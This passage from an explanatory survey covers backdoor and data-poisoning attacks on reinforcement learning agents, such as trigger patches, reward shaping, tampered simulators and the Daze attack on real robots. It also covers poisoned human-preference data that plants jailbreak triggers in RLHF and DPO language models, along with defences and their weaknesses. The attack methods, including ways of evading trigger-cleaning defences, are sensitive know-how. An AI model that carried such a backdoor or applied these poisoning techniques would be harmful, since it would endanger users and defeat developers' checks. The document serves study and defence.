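A backdoored agent plays normally until its trigger appears, so the developer sees good scores and has no obvious reason to suspect an attack. Researchers have studied such backdoors mostly in Atari games, where the agent sees the screen as an image and an attacker can add a trigger pattern to it.

### A patch in the corner of the screen

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) reported the first backdoor attack on the training of deep reinforcement learning agents. The trigger was a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner of the screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker added the patch to the frame the agent was about to see. The attacker then set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it did anything else.

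The penalty matters as much as the bonus because these agents, like those trained with GRPO, learn from how a result compares with an average. If every action earned a reward of +1, they would learn nothing.

Kiourti and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker, both of whom can change frames and rewards. The first trains the agent for a customer and can also override its actions, forcing the target action in half of the patched frames and some other action in the rest. The second only supplies the environment, so they have to wait for the agent to try the target action by itself.

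In tests on six games, the attacker needed to alter as few as 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%. The backdoored agents took the target action 99–100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, they survived for an average of 621 to 660 frames without the patch, about as long as a normal agent (613). With the patch on every frame, they lost a life after 24 to 26 frames, roughly the time between two hits of the ball. The patch did not worsen the normal agent's play.

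The attacker who only supplied the environment did about as well as the one who could override actions. A company that sells training environments could therefore plant such a backdoor without access to its customer's computers, although a customer who inspected the frames might notice the patch.

### Why a fixed bonus can fail

A bonus of +1 works only if the target action doesn't cost the agent much later on. In the corridor, suppose the attacker wants the lamp to send the robot left from square 2. The lamp comes on for one step, and the attacker replaces the reward for that step with +1 for left or −1 for right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's returns are:

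left: 1

right: −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1

The robot still goes right, because square 3 is worth 9. To change this choice, the attacker needs a bonus and a penalty of more than 4.05 each. If the prize were 100 instead of 10, each would have to be more than 40.5, so no fixed amount is enough for every task.

If the bonus is large, the agent may prolong its attempts to see more triggers, because it collects the bonus each time one appears. Its normal play then suffers. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) constructs a task with a short route and a long one, in which the poisoned agent prefers the long route if the discount factor exceeds 1 minus the poisoning rate. If the trigger appears in 1% of states, the agent prefers the long route at any discount factor above 0.99.

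These weaknesses are hard to see in Breakout because single actions matter little. The player can often stand still for several frames without harm, so even a small bonus outweighs any loss.

### Matching the reward to what follows

SleeperNets solves both problems by making the altered reward depend on the value of the next state, V(s′). When the trigger is present, the agent receives

r = 1 − γV(s′) for the target action, and r = −γV(s′) for any other action

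The subtraction cancels everything the agent would earn later. In the corridor, when the lamp is on, going right gives −8.1 at once and 8.1 later, a total of 0. Going left, the target action, gives 1, so it is worth 1 more than going right however large the prize is.

The attacker also has to correct a side effect of this. Square 2 is worth 8.1 with the lamp off but only 1 with the lamp on, so the robot might learn to avoid the square altogether. The attacker adds 0.9 × (8.1 − 1) = 6.39 to the reward for the move that led there to make up the difference.

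With these rewards, the best policy always takes the target action when the trigger is present and otherwise acts exactly as it would have without the attack. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the true values. The attack works fully only if training finds the best policy.

Real attackers have to estimate the values, so they wait until an attempt has ended, add up the discounted rewards that followed each step, and edit the record before the agent learns from it. This requires control of the training process. An environment supplier who must send each reward immediately doesn't have that control. Rathbun and colleagues cite industry figures on data breaches to argue that intruders often get into servers, but those figures don't measure how often intruders reach a training run.

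The researchers tested agents trained with PPO on Breakout, Qbert, car racing, motorway merging, a robot car and Bitcoin trading. The attacker could alter between 0.005% and 0.5% of observations, depending on the task. SleeperNets achieved a 100% success rate in all six, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal score. The version of TrojDRL that doesn't override actions reached 57% in motorway merging and 73% in car racing, where the agent also kept only about a quarter of its normal score.

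These are the best results from several settings. In car racing, SleeperNets succeeded 22–23% of the time without the subtraction and 97–100% with it. The size of the bonus mattered more in motorway merging, where even with the full subtraction, success rose from 34% with a bonus of 5 to 99% with a bonus of 10.

### Staying within the normal range of rewards

A reward of −8.1 would stand out in a corridor where no real reward is below zero. In Qbert, normal rewards lie between 0 and 1 after standard processing, but TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced values from −5 to +6, which a one-line check would catch. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the attacker's bonus or penalty even if nobody is looking for an attack.

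*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) therefore limits every attack to rewards within the range already seen in training. It also introduces Q-Incept, an attack that falsifies the agent's record of its own actions. Suppose the robot goes right from square 2 with the lamp off and later reaches the prize of 10. The attacker edits the stored record to show that the lamp was on and the robot went left. The robot learns from this record that going left when the lamp is on leads to the large prize, although it never made that move.

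The attacker trains a separate Q-network on the agent's data to choose which steps to edit, favouring those where the agent did unusually well or badly. The attacker then sets the reward for the target action to the highest value seen so far, and the reward for other actions to the lowest. The table shows how often each attack produced the target action under these limits.

| Task | Share of steps altered | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Q-Incept |
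|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 54.0% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Qbert | 0.3% | 22.5% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Pac-Man | 0.3% | 13.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Computer network defence | 1% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| Motorway merging | 10% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

The false actions account for most of Q-Incept's advantage. Without them, its success rate in network defence stayed below 5%. The design of an environment can also make an attack harder. Motorway merging was the most difficult task to attack, probably because all its rewards are positive, which rules out real penalties, and because a crash ends the attempt and forfeits all later rewards.

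Q-Incept needs even more access than SleeperNets, since the attacker must rewrite actions as well as observations and rewards. It also leaves a trace. A developer who kept a separate log of the actions the game actually received could compare it with the training records. (A later attack needs no access to rewards at all, because it works through the simulator.)

### Changing only the pixels

In *Execute Order 66* (2022), Foley, Goldstein and colleagues left rewards and actions alone and made changes to the images that are very hard to see. They adapted a method from supervised learning called gradient alignment. A neural network learns by moving its parameters in the direction that most reduces its training error, and that direction depends on the training data. The attacker works out which direction would teach the agent the unwanted action, then adjusts the pixels until ordinary training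 moves the parameters the same way. The quantity to minimise is

1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. It is 0 when they coincide and 1 when they are at right angles.

The researchers first chose a single game state in which the agent should misbehave. In Breakout, they could induce any of the four actions by changing each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Seaquest, a submarine game with 18 actions, was harder. In the chosen state, normal agents usually moved up and right while firing. When the researchers altered 25% of the training data by at most 1, agents moved left 77% of the time when that was the target action, but moved down only 30% of the time when that was the target. With changes of up to 8, the figures were 93% and 66%. The average score of these agents fell from about 1,700 to between 850 and 950, so a developer would probably have noticed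 the problem.

They also used a watermark of vertical lines over a quarter of the screen as a trigger that works in any state. In Breakout, altering 5% of the data by at most 8 made the agent take the target action 97–99.5% of the time, with only small drops in score.

These attacks change each image only slightly, but they altered 5% to 25% of frames, compared with 0.025% for TrojDRL. The attacker also has to read the agent's current parameters throughout training, because PPO discards old data and each new batch needs new changes. When Foley and colleagues computed the changes on a different agent, the attack failed completely, even with all the training data altered. Someone who can read the parameters at every update is probably already inside the training system, where changing the rewards may be easier.

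Whoever trains the agent is most likely to have all this access, so these attacks are most realistic when a customer outsources training or downloads a finished agent. The attacker must still be able to show the agent the trigger after deployment. In these experiments, the researchers put the trigger directly into the agent's input, which is easier than placing an object in front of a real camera and having it look the same from every distance.

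### Removing the trigger from what the agent sees

Methods that detect backdoors in image classifiers have had mixed results with agents. Kiourti and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that pushes a network towards one particular output. It found a pattern close to the real patch in a Breakout agent with a single target action. It failed when the attacker had trained the agent to act at random when the patch appeared, because the patch did not push the network towards any single output. Another method, which looks for a separate cluster of suspicious training examples, failed because there were too few such examples to form a cluster.

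In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) clean each observation before the agent sees it. The defender collects frames from an environment without triggers, works out how they normally vary, and removes any other variation from later frames. With enough trigger-free frames, the agent is guaranteed to perform almost as well as possible even when the trigger is present, provided the trigger lies outside the normal variation.

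An attacker can keep the cleaning step from removing a trigger by choosing one that looks like part of the game. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) used a tile missing from Breakout's wall, in a position where the game's rules make a gap practically impossible. The cleaning step left the trigger in place, and the backdoor still worked.

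An attacker can also adapt to the defence. With an ordinary trigger, Bharti's method cut Q-Incept's success rate in Qbert to 18% while the agent kept a high score. Rathbun and colleagues then ran the cleaning step themselves, saw that it left a smudge where the trigger had been, and trained the agent to respond to the smudge. After that, no setting of the defence gave both a low attack success rate and a good score. *TooBadRL* (2025) found a similar weakness in four control tasks, where cleaning reduced the effect of optimised triggers by less than 6%.

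### Finding the backdoor and retraining

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained agent. An attack like TrojDRL trains the agent to predict high rewards when the trigger is present, so BIRD searches for a pattern that raises the agent's estimate of future reward. It then adds this pattern to a clean game. If the real score collapses, the agent probably has a backdoor. In Space Invaders, this test separated five backdoored agents from five normal ones without error.

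To remove the backdoor, BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the pattern and retrains the agent with the pattern present and the true rewards restored. The table gives average scores for agents trained with TrojDRL to act at random when the trigger appears.

| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Qbert, no trigger | Qbert, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | 8 | 13,488 | 150 |
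| Extra training in a clean game | 317 | 11 | 13,151 | 173 |
| Bharti's cleaning step | 142 | 140 | 4,941 | 6,180 |
| BIRD | 320 | 269 | 13,389 | 12,694 |

Extra training in a clean game barely helps, because the agent never encounters the trigger and so doesn't unlearn its response. BIRD restores most of the lost score, but it needs a clean copy of the environment and, in its standard form, the network that estimates future rewards. It may also fail against SleeperNets, a later attack, because it searches for patterns that raise this estimate, whereas SleeperNets can lower it. In the corridor, SleeperNets lowers the value of square 2 from 8.1 to 1 when the lamp is on.

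### Watching the agent at work

Other defences look for signs that a backdoor has just become active. Vyas and colleagues recorded the normal range of activity in an agent's neurons and raised an alarm when too many neurons left that range. In a simple grid world, their best detector caught 92% of episodes with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of the others. They picked that detector by comparing many settings on episodes with known triggers, which a real defender wouldn't have. And if only one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, the defender would get about 30 false alarms for each real one.

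Defenders may have time to react to an alarm before a backdoored agent fails. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that backdoored Atari agents typically need at least seven bad actions in a row to fail, so it tests whether a defender can detect the problem within the first four. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) reports that its detector ranks a triggered case as more suspicious than a clean one over 90% of the time in each Atari game tested.

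Some triggers are harder to spot because they consist of an opponent's moves over many steps, and no single frame looks unusual. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) addressed such backdoors in competitive games. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to search for the triggering moves before deployment. If an opponent later makes similar moves, the defence plans a few steps ahead and replaces the agent's action with a safer one. This raised a backdoored humanoid fighter's win rate from 35% to 53% without retraining the agent or accessing its parameters, but the defender needs a reasonably accurate simulator that can run while the agent is in use.

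## A simulator that changes what actions do

BIRD and Plan2Cleanse both need a simulator that the defender can trust. But many developers train agents in simulators that other people wrote, and whoever writes a simulator decides where each action leads. An attacker who changes where actions lead can make an agent learn the wrong policy even though every reward it receives is correct.

### Changing where actions lead

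Suppose an attacker wants the corridor robot to go left on square 2 and take the small prize. Going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 8.1. The attacker leaves the rewards alone but changes the simulator so that a move to the right from square 2 fails 97% of the time and leaves the robot where it is. The robot now needs so many tries to reach square 3 that going right is worth just under 2, and it learns to go left. This policy is correct in the altered simulator, but the robot will also follow it in the real corridor.

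The attacker can make a smaller change if failed moves lead somewhere worse. If they led to a dead end worth 0, a failure rate of 76% would be enough.

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studied such attacks in general. Its attacker knows the environment's rewards and transition probabilities but not the agent's learning algorithm. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that changing transitions is more natural than changing rewards in some applications. In stock management, for example, supply and demand determine the next state, and in a chat system the state is the conversation so far.

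The attacker looks for the smallest change that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by a margin ε. With 100 states and two actions there are more than 10³⁰ policies, far too many to compare. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only needs to compare the target policy with the 100 policies that differ from it in a single state.

The calculation is still harder than for false rewards, because changing the transitions also changes how often the agent visits each state. For a row of 100 states, finding the best attack took 0.6 seconds when the attacker could change only rewards and 127 seconds when they could change only transitions.

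An attack on transitions alone may also be impossible. If every state gives the same reward, no destination is worse than any other, so the attacker can't punish the agent by changing where its actions lead. In a test with four states, changing transitions could not put the target policy ahead by a margin of more than 0.75, while false rewards worked for every margin the researchers tried.

### Why changing both can be cheaper

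An extended version of this work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), lets the attacker change rewards and transitions together. For each action in each state, the cost is

C_r × (change in the reward) + C_p × (sum of the changes in the transition probabilities)

The weights C_r and C_p set how heavily each kind of change counts against the attacker, for instance because a developer might notice it. Redirecting an action from one next state to another lowers one probability and raises another, so both changes count.

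Lowering the reward reduces the action's value by 1/C_r per unit of cost. Redirecting the action from a state s′ to the worst state reduces it by

γ (V(s′) − V(worst)) / (2C_p)

where V is the value of a state to an agent that follows the target policy. Redirection is therefore efficient when s′ is a very good state and inefficient when s′ is only slightly better than the worst one. The attacker can redirect the best outcomes first and lower the reward to make up the rest.

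For example, suppose both weights are 1, γ is 0.9, and the worst state is worth 0. An action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 1, and the attacker has to reduce the action's value by 4.7.

- With rewards alone, the cost is 4.7.
- With transitions alone, redirecting the better outcome reduces the value by 4.5 at a cost of 1. The remaining 0.2 has to come from the state worth 1, which costs another 0.44, for a total of 1.44.
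- With both, the attacker redirects the better outcome at a cost of 1 and lowers the reward by 0.2, for a total of 1.2.

(The example ignores a technical condition that the attacker must keep at least a small fraction δ of every original transition probability.)

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that every successful attack costs at least

(1 − γ + γδα) g / (2/C_r + γS/C_p)

Here g is the largest amount by which another action beats the target action, and S is the difference in value between the best and worst states. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the destinations of different actions overlap. A larger S lowers the minimum cost, because moving the agent from the best state to the worst then does more harm. If transitions are too costly to change, the destinations don't overlap, and C_r is 1, the formula becomes (1 − γ)g/2, which has the same form as Ma's lower limit for editing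 a log. The upper limit is the cost of applying the example's method, which redirects the best outcomes and then lowers the reward, to every action that needs it.

In a live training run, an attacker who tampers with the target action has to keep doing so indefinitely, because the agent ends up taking that action almost all the time. Tampering only with the other actions takes less total change in the long run, even if each change has to be larger, because the agent gradually stops taking those actions. In the tests, the average amount of tampering per step kept falling for an agent that explored less over time, but levelled off for a Q-learning agent that kept exploring at a constant rate.

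### Replacing the agent's actions

An attacker can also swap the agent's action for another before the environment carries it out, without changing the environment's rules. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attacker that leaves the agent's action unchanged when it matches the target policy and otherwise replaces it with the worst available action. Every alternative then appears as bad as the worst one, so the agent learns the target policy.

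This fails if the target policy is the worst policy, because the attacker has nothing worse to substitute. That restriction probably explains an apparent conflict with *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which concludes that an attacker needs to manipulate both rewards and actions when rewards have a fixed range.

Sun and colleagues show that swapping an action before the environment carries it out puts the same data in the agent's memory as falsifying the record of what the agent did. The agent can easily prevent false records because it knows which action it chose, but it can't see which action the environment carried out. A log of the actions sent to a game would therefore reveal Q-Incept but not a swap inside the game.

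Liu and Lai's attacker can start without knowing the environment, but has to watch the rewards to find out which actions are bad. The supplier of a simulator often can't see the rewards, because robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet typically receive an action and return the next state, and the customer's own program calculates the reward. The supplier may not even know what the customer wants the robot to do.

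### How Daze works

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces Daze, an attack that a supplier in this position could use. Daze punishes the agent by making it act at random, which is bad in almost every task.

1. Most of the time, the simulator works correctly. After a small share of steps, it adds the trigger to what the agent sees.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It shows the agent the same situation without the trigger, and the agent carries on as usual.
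3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. During this time the agent is "dazed", and the simulator adds a different mark to what it sees, which separates these steps from normal ones.

In the corridor, suppose the trigger is the lamp and the attacker wants the robot to go left from square 2 when it is on. If the robot chooses left, the simulator turns the lamp off and leaves the robot on square 2. The robot has lost one turn and then goes right as usual, for a return of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. If it chooses right, the simulator moves it at random. After a single random move, its expected return is

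0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 9 = 5.05

and if the random moves continue until it reaches a prize, the return is about 3.04. The robot therefore learns to choose left when the lamp is on. In the real corridor, that choice takes it to the small prize.

The agent never experiences the consequences of the target action during training. The attacker can therefore choose even the most harmful action as the target, which Liu and Lai's method doesn't allow.

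Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, such as motor speeds, and would rarely hit the exact target by chance. Daze therefore makes the punishment proportional to the error. In most of the experiments, an action 0.5 away from the target led to four random steps and one 0.25 away led to two, so the agent could learn which actions were closer.

### What the theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state, it does better than a random action would. They assume that for every policy that falls short of this, some reasonable policy does better in all states. In other words, acting at random is never part of the best policy. They then prove two theorems:

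- Every policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger is present.
- Every such policy is also optimal in the honest simulator when the trigger is absent.

Both follow because an agent that obeys the trigger can do as well in the tampered simulator as in the original, while an agent that disobeys has to act at random for a while and, by assumption, does worse. In the version that the proofs cover, when the agent takes the target action, the simulator carries out whatever the agent would have done without the trigger. A real simulator can't determine what that is, so it returns the clean situation and lets the agent choose, and the robot in the corridor loses one turn.

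The assumption can fail in some states. For example, if two routes to a goal are equally long, choosing between them at random is as good as choosing deliberately. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work if the agent is likely to reach a state where random actions lead to worse results. The theorems also cover only optimal policies, and training usually produces suboptimal ones, so the attack's success rate has to be measured in experiments.

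### Results in simulation

The researchers trained agents with PPO on three MuJoCo control tasks, four Atari games and two robot tasks of their own. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| Task | Steps with trigger | Steps with random actions | Attack success rate | Score with Daze | Score without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
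| Hopper | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Qbert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
| Pac-Man | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |
| Intersection (Turtlebot) | 1% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter (Fetch) | 1% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

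The poisoning rate of 1% or 0.3% includes only the steps with a trigger. In Half Cheetah, the simulator randomised actions on another 2% of steps, so it tampered with about 3% in total.

The agents' normal scores gave little sign of the attack. The largest drop was 11% in the Waiter task, where results varied widely between training runs. Some poisoned agents scored higher than unpoisoned ones. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that occasional random actions may make agents more robust, but scores in Frogger also varied a lot, so the difference may be due to chance.

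In the MuJoCo tasks, Daze did much better than versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets that the researchers had adapted for continuous actions, even though those attacks can read and change rewards. The best result from the adapted attacks was 65.5%, in Reacher. In the Atari games, SleeperNets reached 100%, slightly more than Daze.

The length of the punishment mattered more than the number of triggers. In Hopper, with the trigger on 1% of steps, the attack's success rate was 40% when the punishment was an eighth of its usual length, 92% at the usual length and 96% at twice the usual length. With half the usual punishment, raising the number of triggers lowered the success rate, from 80% with triggers on 0.25% of steps to 55% with triggers on 2%.

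The learning algorithm also affected the results. Agents trained with TD3 on the MuJoCo tasks took the target action at least 99.5% of the time. A deep Q-network playing Breakout took the target action only 74% of the time with triggers on 0.3% of steps, and 90% with triggers on 1%.

In the MuJoCo tests, the trigger was an extra number that the researchers added to the agent's input, so these tests don't show whether a developer would notice it. In Atari, the trigger was a checkerboard pattern in the corner of the screen. The robot tasks were more realistic because the trigger was an object in front of a camera.

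### From the simulator to real robots

In the Intersection task, a small wheeled Turtlebot has to wait for another robot before crossing. In the Waiter task, a larger Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both robots use depth cameras, which measure how far away things are. Rathbun and colleagues built simulated versions of both rooms, trained the agents in them with Daze, and then ran the agents on the physical robots.

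The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. During training, the simulator varied the foam's position and size slightly so that the agent would recognise it under real conditions. The Turtlebot waited and crossed safely without the foam, but when the foam was in view, it began to stop, then drove on and hit the other robot. The Fetch robot normally delivered the ball, but when it saw the foam, it turned sharply left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball.

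The researchers say nobody had previously shown a reinforcement learning backdoor working on a physical robot, but their evidence from the hardware consists of videos and speed measurements from individual runs. The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% come from the simulator, so the experiments don't measure how often the trigger works in a real room. The real rooms also had plain walls and closely matched the simulated ones, which makes it easier to transfer the backdoor from the simulator to the robot.

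### Why the tampering is hard to find

A developer who looked at the training data might see strange shapes, noisy images and actions that don't have their usual effect, but many legitimate simulators produce these on purpose. In domain randomisation, a standard technique in robotics, the simulator varies features such as lighting, friction and sensor noise so that the agent can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. Some methods also disturb the agent's actions. Rathbun and colleagues found that bright objects made their real depth camera return zeros for part of the image, so a trigger that looked like this fault could be mistaken for a realistic detail.

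Developers often run hundreds or thousands of copies of a simulator at once, and the amount of data this produces makes inspection even harder. Rewards are easier to check because each is a single number that the developer can often recalculate.

Rathbun and colleagues suggest that a well-disguised version could be nearly undetectable, but they didn't build one and test it against a detector. Even a disguised attack would leave a pattern, because ordinary randomisation doesn't depend on whether the agent has just taken the target action when a trigger was present. A tester could send random actions to the simulator and look for bursts of ignored actions that follow some actions but not others. With triggers on 0.3% of steps, a million test steps would contain about 3,000 triggers, and in a game with six actions, the random action would match the target action on about 500 of them. But the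 tester doesn't know what the trigger looks like, and the attacker could program the simulator to work normally during short tests.

Bharti's cleaning step and BIRD both need an environment without triggers, which a customer with a tampered simulator doesn't have. The customer could collect data on a real robot or in a second simulator, but real data is expensive, and even two untampered simulators differ from each other. BIRD might also miss Daze's trigger, as it might miss SleeperNets', because the trigger lowers a state's value. In the corridor, Daze's trigger lowers the value of square 2 from 8.1 to 7.29.

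For now, Rathbun and colleagues recommend using simulators that are open source or written by the developer, so that a reviewer can look for code that makes an action's effect depend on a mark in the image. This precaution is useful, but the suspicious code may sit among hundreds of lines of legitimate randomisation. A customer who rents a simulator from a cloud provider also can't be sure that the provider runs the published code.

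The code a reviewer reads may also differ from the code that gets installed. Endor Labs' *A new npm package for Web3 and MEV developers* describes a package whose published files were clean but which downloaded its malicious code during installation. A decoy with the same name made the download look routine. A developer therefore has to inspect what the installer put on the machine, including any other packages it fetched.

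Reading code also doesn't help when the tampering is in a neural network. Developers often train an agent alongside other agents, such as opponents in a game, and these are part of its environment too. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack in which third-party agents influence the training data only by making legal moves. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time at its best and cut the victim's returns by 80%. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar risk, that a poisoned dataset or a downloaded model can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

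## Falsified human preferences and the reward model

In RLHF, a dishonest annotator can't set any reward directly, but their false comparisons can teach the reward model to give false rewards.

### From comparisons to rewards

Each comparison consists of a prompt x, a response y⁺ that the annotator preferred and a response y⁻ that they rejected. The reward model r gives each response a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, converts the gap between the two numbers into the probability that a person prefers y⁺:

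σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the choice the annotator made:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the reward model currently gives a refusal a score of 1.5 and a harmful answer 0.5, so the refusal leads by 1. If the annotator preferred the refusal, the loss is 0.313 and its gradient with respect to the lead is −0.269, so training increases the lead. If a dishonest annotator flipped the label, the loss is 1.313 and the gradient is +0.731, so training reduces the lead, and at this lead one flipped pair outweighs two correct ones.

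The flip changes the gradient by exactly 1, whatever the lead. At a lead of 3, for example, the gradient goes from −0.047 to +0.953.

As the lead shrinks, however, each flipped pair reduces it less and each correct pair increases it more. If a tenth of the labels on similar pairs are false, the two effects balance at a lead of 2.2, and the refusal still scores higher. The attacker would have to falsify more than half of these labels to reverse the order. They can get around this with a trigger, an unusual word that they add to their own prompts. All the labels on prompts with that word are then false, even though they are a tiny share of the dataset.

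### Two steps to a backdoor

The reward model first has to learn the false preference. The policy then has to produce the behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours, and repeat it. The attacker does not directly control this second step, because the policy generates the responses and the reward model scores them.

Suppose the policy gives a harmful answer to 2% of harmful requests. If 0.5% of the training prompts contain the trigger, only one attempt in 10,000 can earn the false reward. If 5% contain it, one in 1,000 can.

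Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested both steps in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful prompts, adds a secret trigger and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The attacker wants to create a universal backdoor, which makes the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger.

They simulated the attack on Anthropic's public "harmless-base" dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer response higher.

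| Share of pairs poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

The reward model already scored the harmful response higher more often than not when 212 pairs, or 0.5% of the dataset, were poisoned. (One passage in the paper incorrectly gives this share as 0.05%.) The larger model did no better, as its accuracy with the trigger fell from 76.3% to 45.1%. Accuracy without the trigger didn't fall. Six other triggers also worked, including one only one token long.

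A reward model that reversed all its original judgements would score about 27%. The reversal is therefore far from complete at 0.5% but nearly complete at 5%.

Changing the final policy took about ten times as much poison. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with PPO and scored their answers to 224 test prompts with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% in both model sizes and became stronger at 10%. The reward model was almost fully reversed at 4%, so a misled reward model is not enough to produce the backdoor in the policy. They suggest that more poison also helps because the policy is trained on more triggered prompts and has more chances to discover the rewarded behaviour.

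At 3%, the attack succeeded if PPO went through the data twice, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It also succeeded at 3% when the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but this backdoor generalized poorly to other topics. Choosing the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness gave little advantage over choosing at random.

The experiment assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for PPO and doesn't check the labels. Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned data for supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They state that the attack works without this step, but *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* casts doubt on that. In its tests on newer models, poisoning even 5% of the preference data had almost no effect on the final policy unless the fine-tuning data was poisoned too. An attacker who can reach only the preference data may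 therefore need to poison more than 5% of it.

### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the second step by training the policy on the comparisons themselves. When RLHF includes the usual penalty, with weight β, for moving away from a reference model π_ref, its best policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

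L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The policy now acts as its own reward model. Training on a flipped pair directly makes the harmful response more likely relative to the refusal. The policy doesn't have to generate the harmful response first, because it is already in the dataset.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested DPO on the same dataset with three models of about 7 billion parameters. Their most effective attacker trains a clean DPO model, then flips the pairs on which that model most strongly favours the correct response. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts were after five passes through the data.

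| Share of pairs poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen with the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

In DPO, poisoning a carefully selected 0.5% of the pairs did as much harm as poisoning 4% at random. PPO needed 4–5%, so Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is easier to poison. They suspect that PPO resists selected flips because it learns in two stages, whereas DPO learns in one, and selected flips maximise the error in that stage. With random flips, both methods needed about 4–5%.

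The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. After two passes through the data, the selected 0.5% gave a rating of only 2.09, against 1.99 for random flips, while most of Rando and Tramèr's PPO runs made a single pass. The selection also requires access to the whole dataset and to the model, so an annotator who sees only their own assignments couldn't choose pairs this way. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models, and even Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5%.

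*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* gives better evidence that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO, because it used random flips for both methods rather than carefully selected ones. The model trained with DPO complied with every triggered request once 2% of its preference data was false, with no other poisoning. This fits the explanation that a model trained with PPO has to discover the harmful behaviour, while one trained with DPO only has to copy it.

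Without a trigger, the attacker has to outweigh the honest labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to flip 25% of the pairs to make Mistral generally harmful when they selected the pairs carefully, and 50% when they selected them at random. Attacks with other aims may need far fewer flipped labels. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier attacks that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of labels.

### How many flips an attack needs

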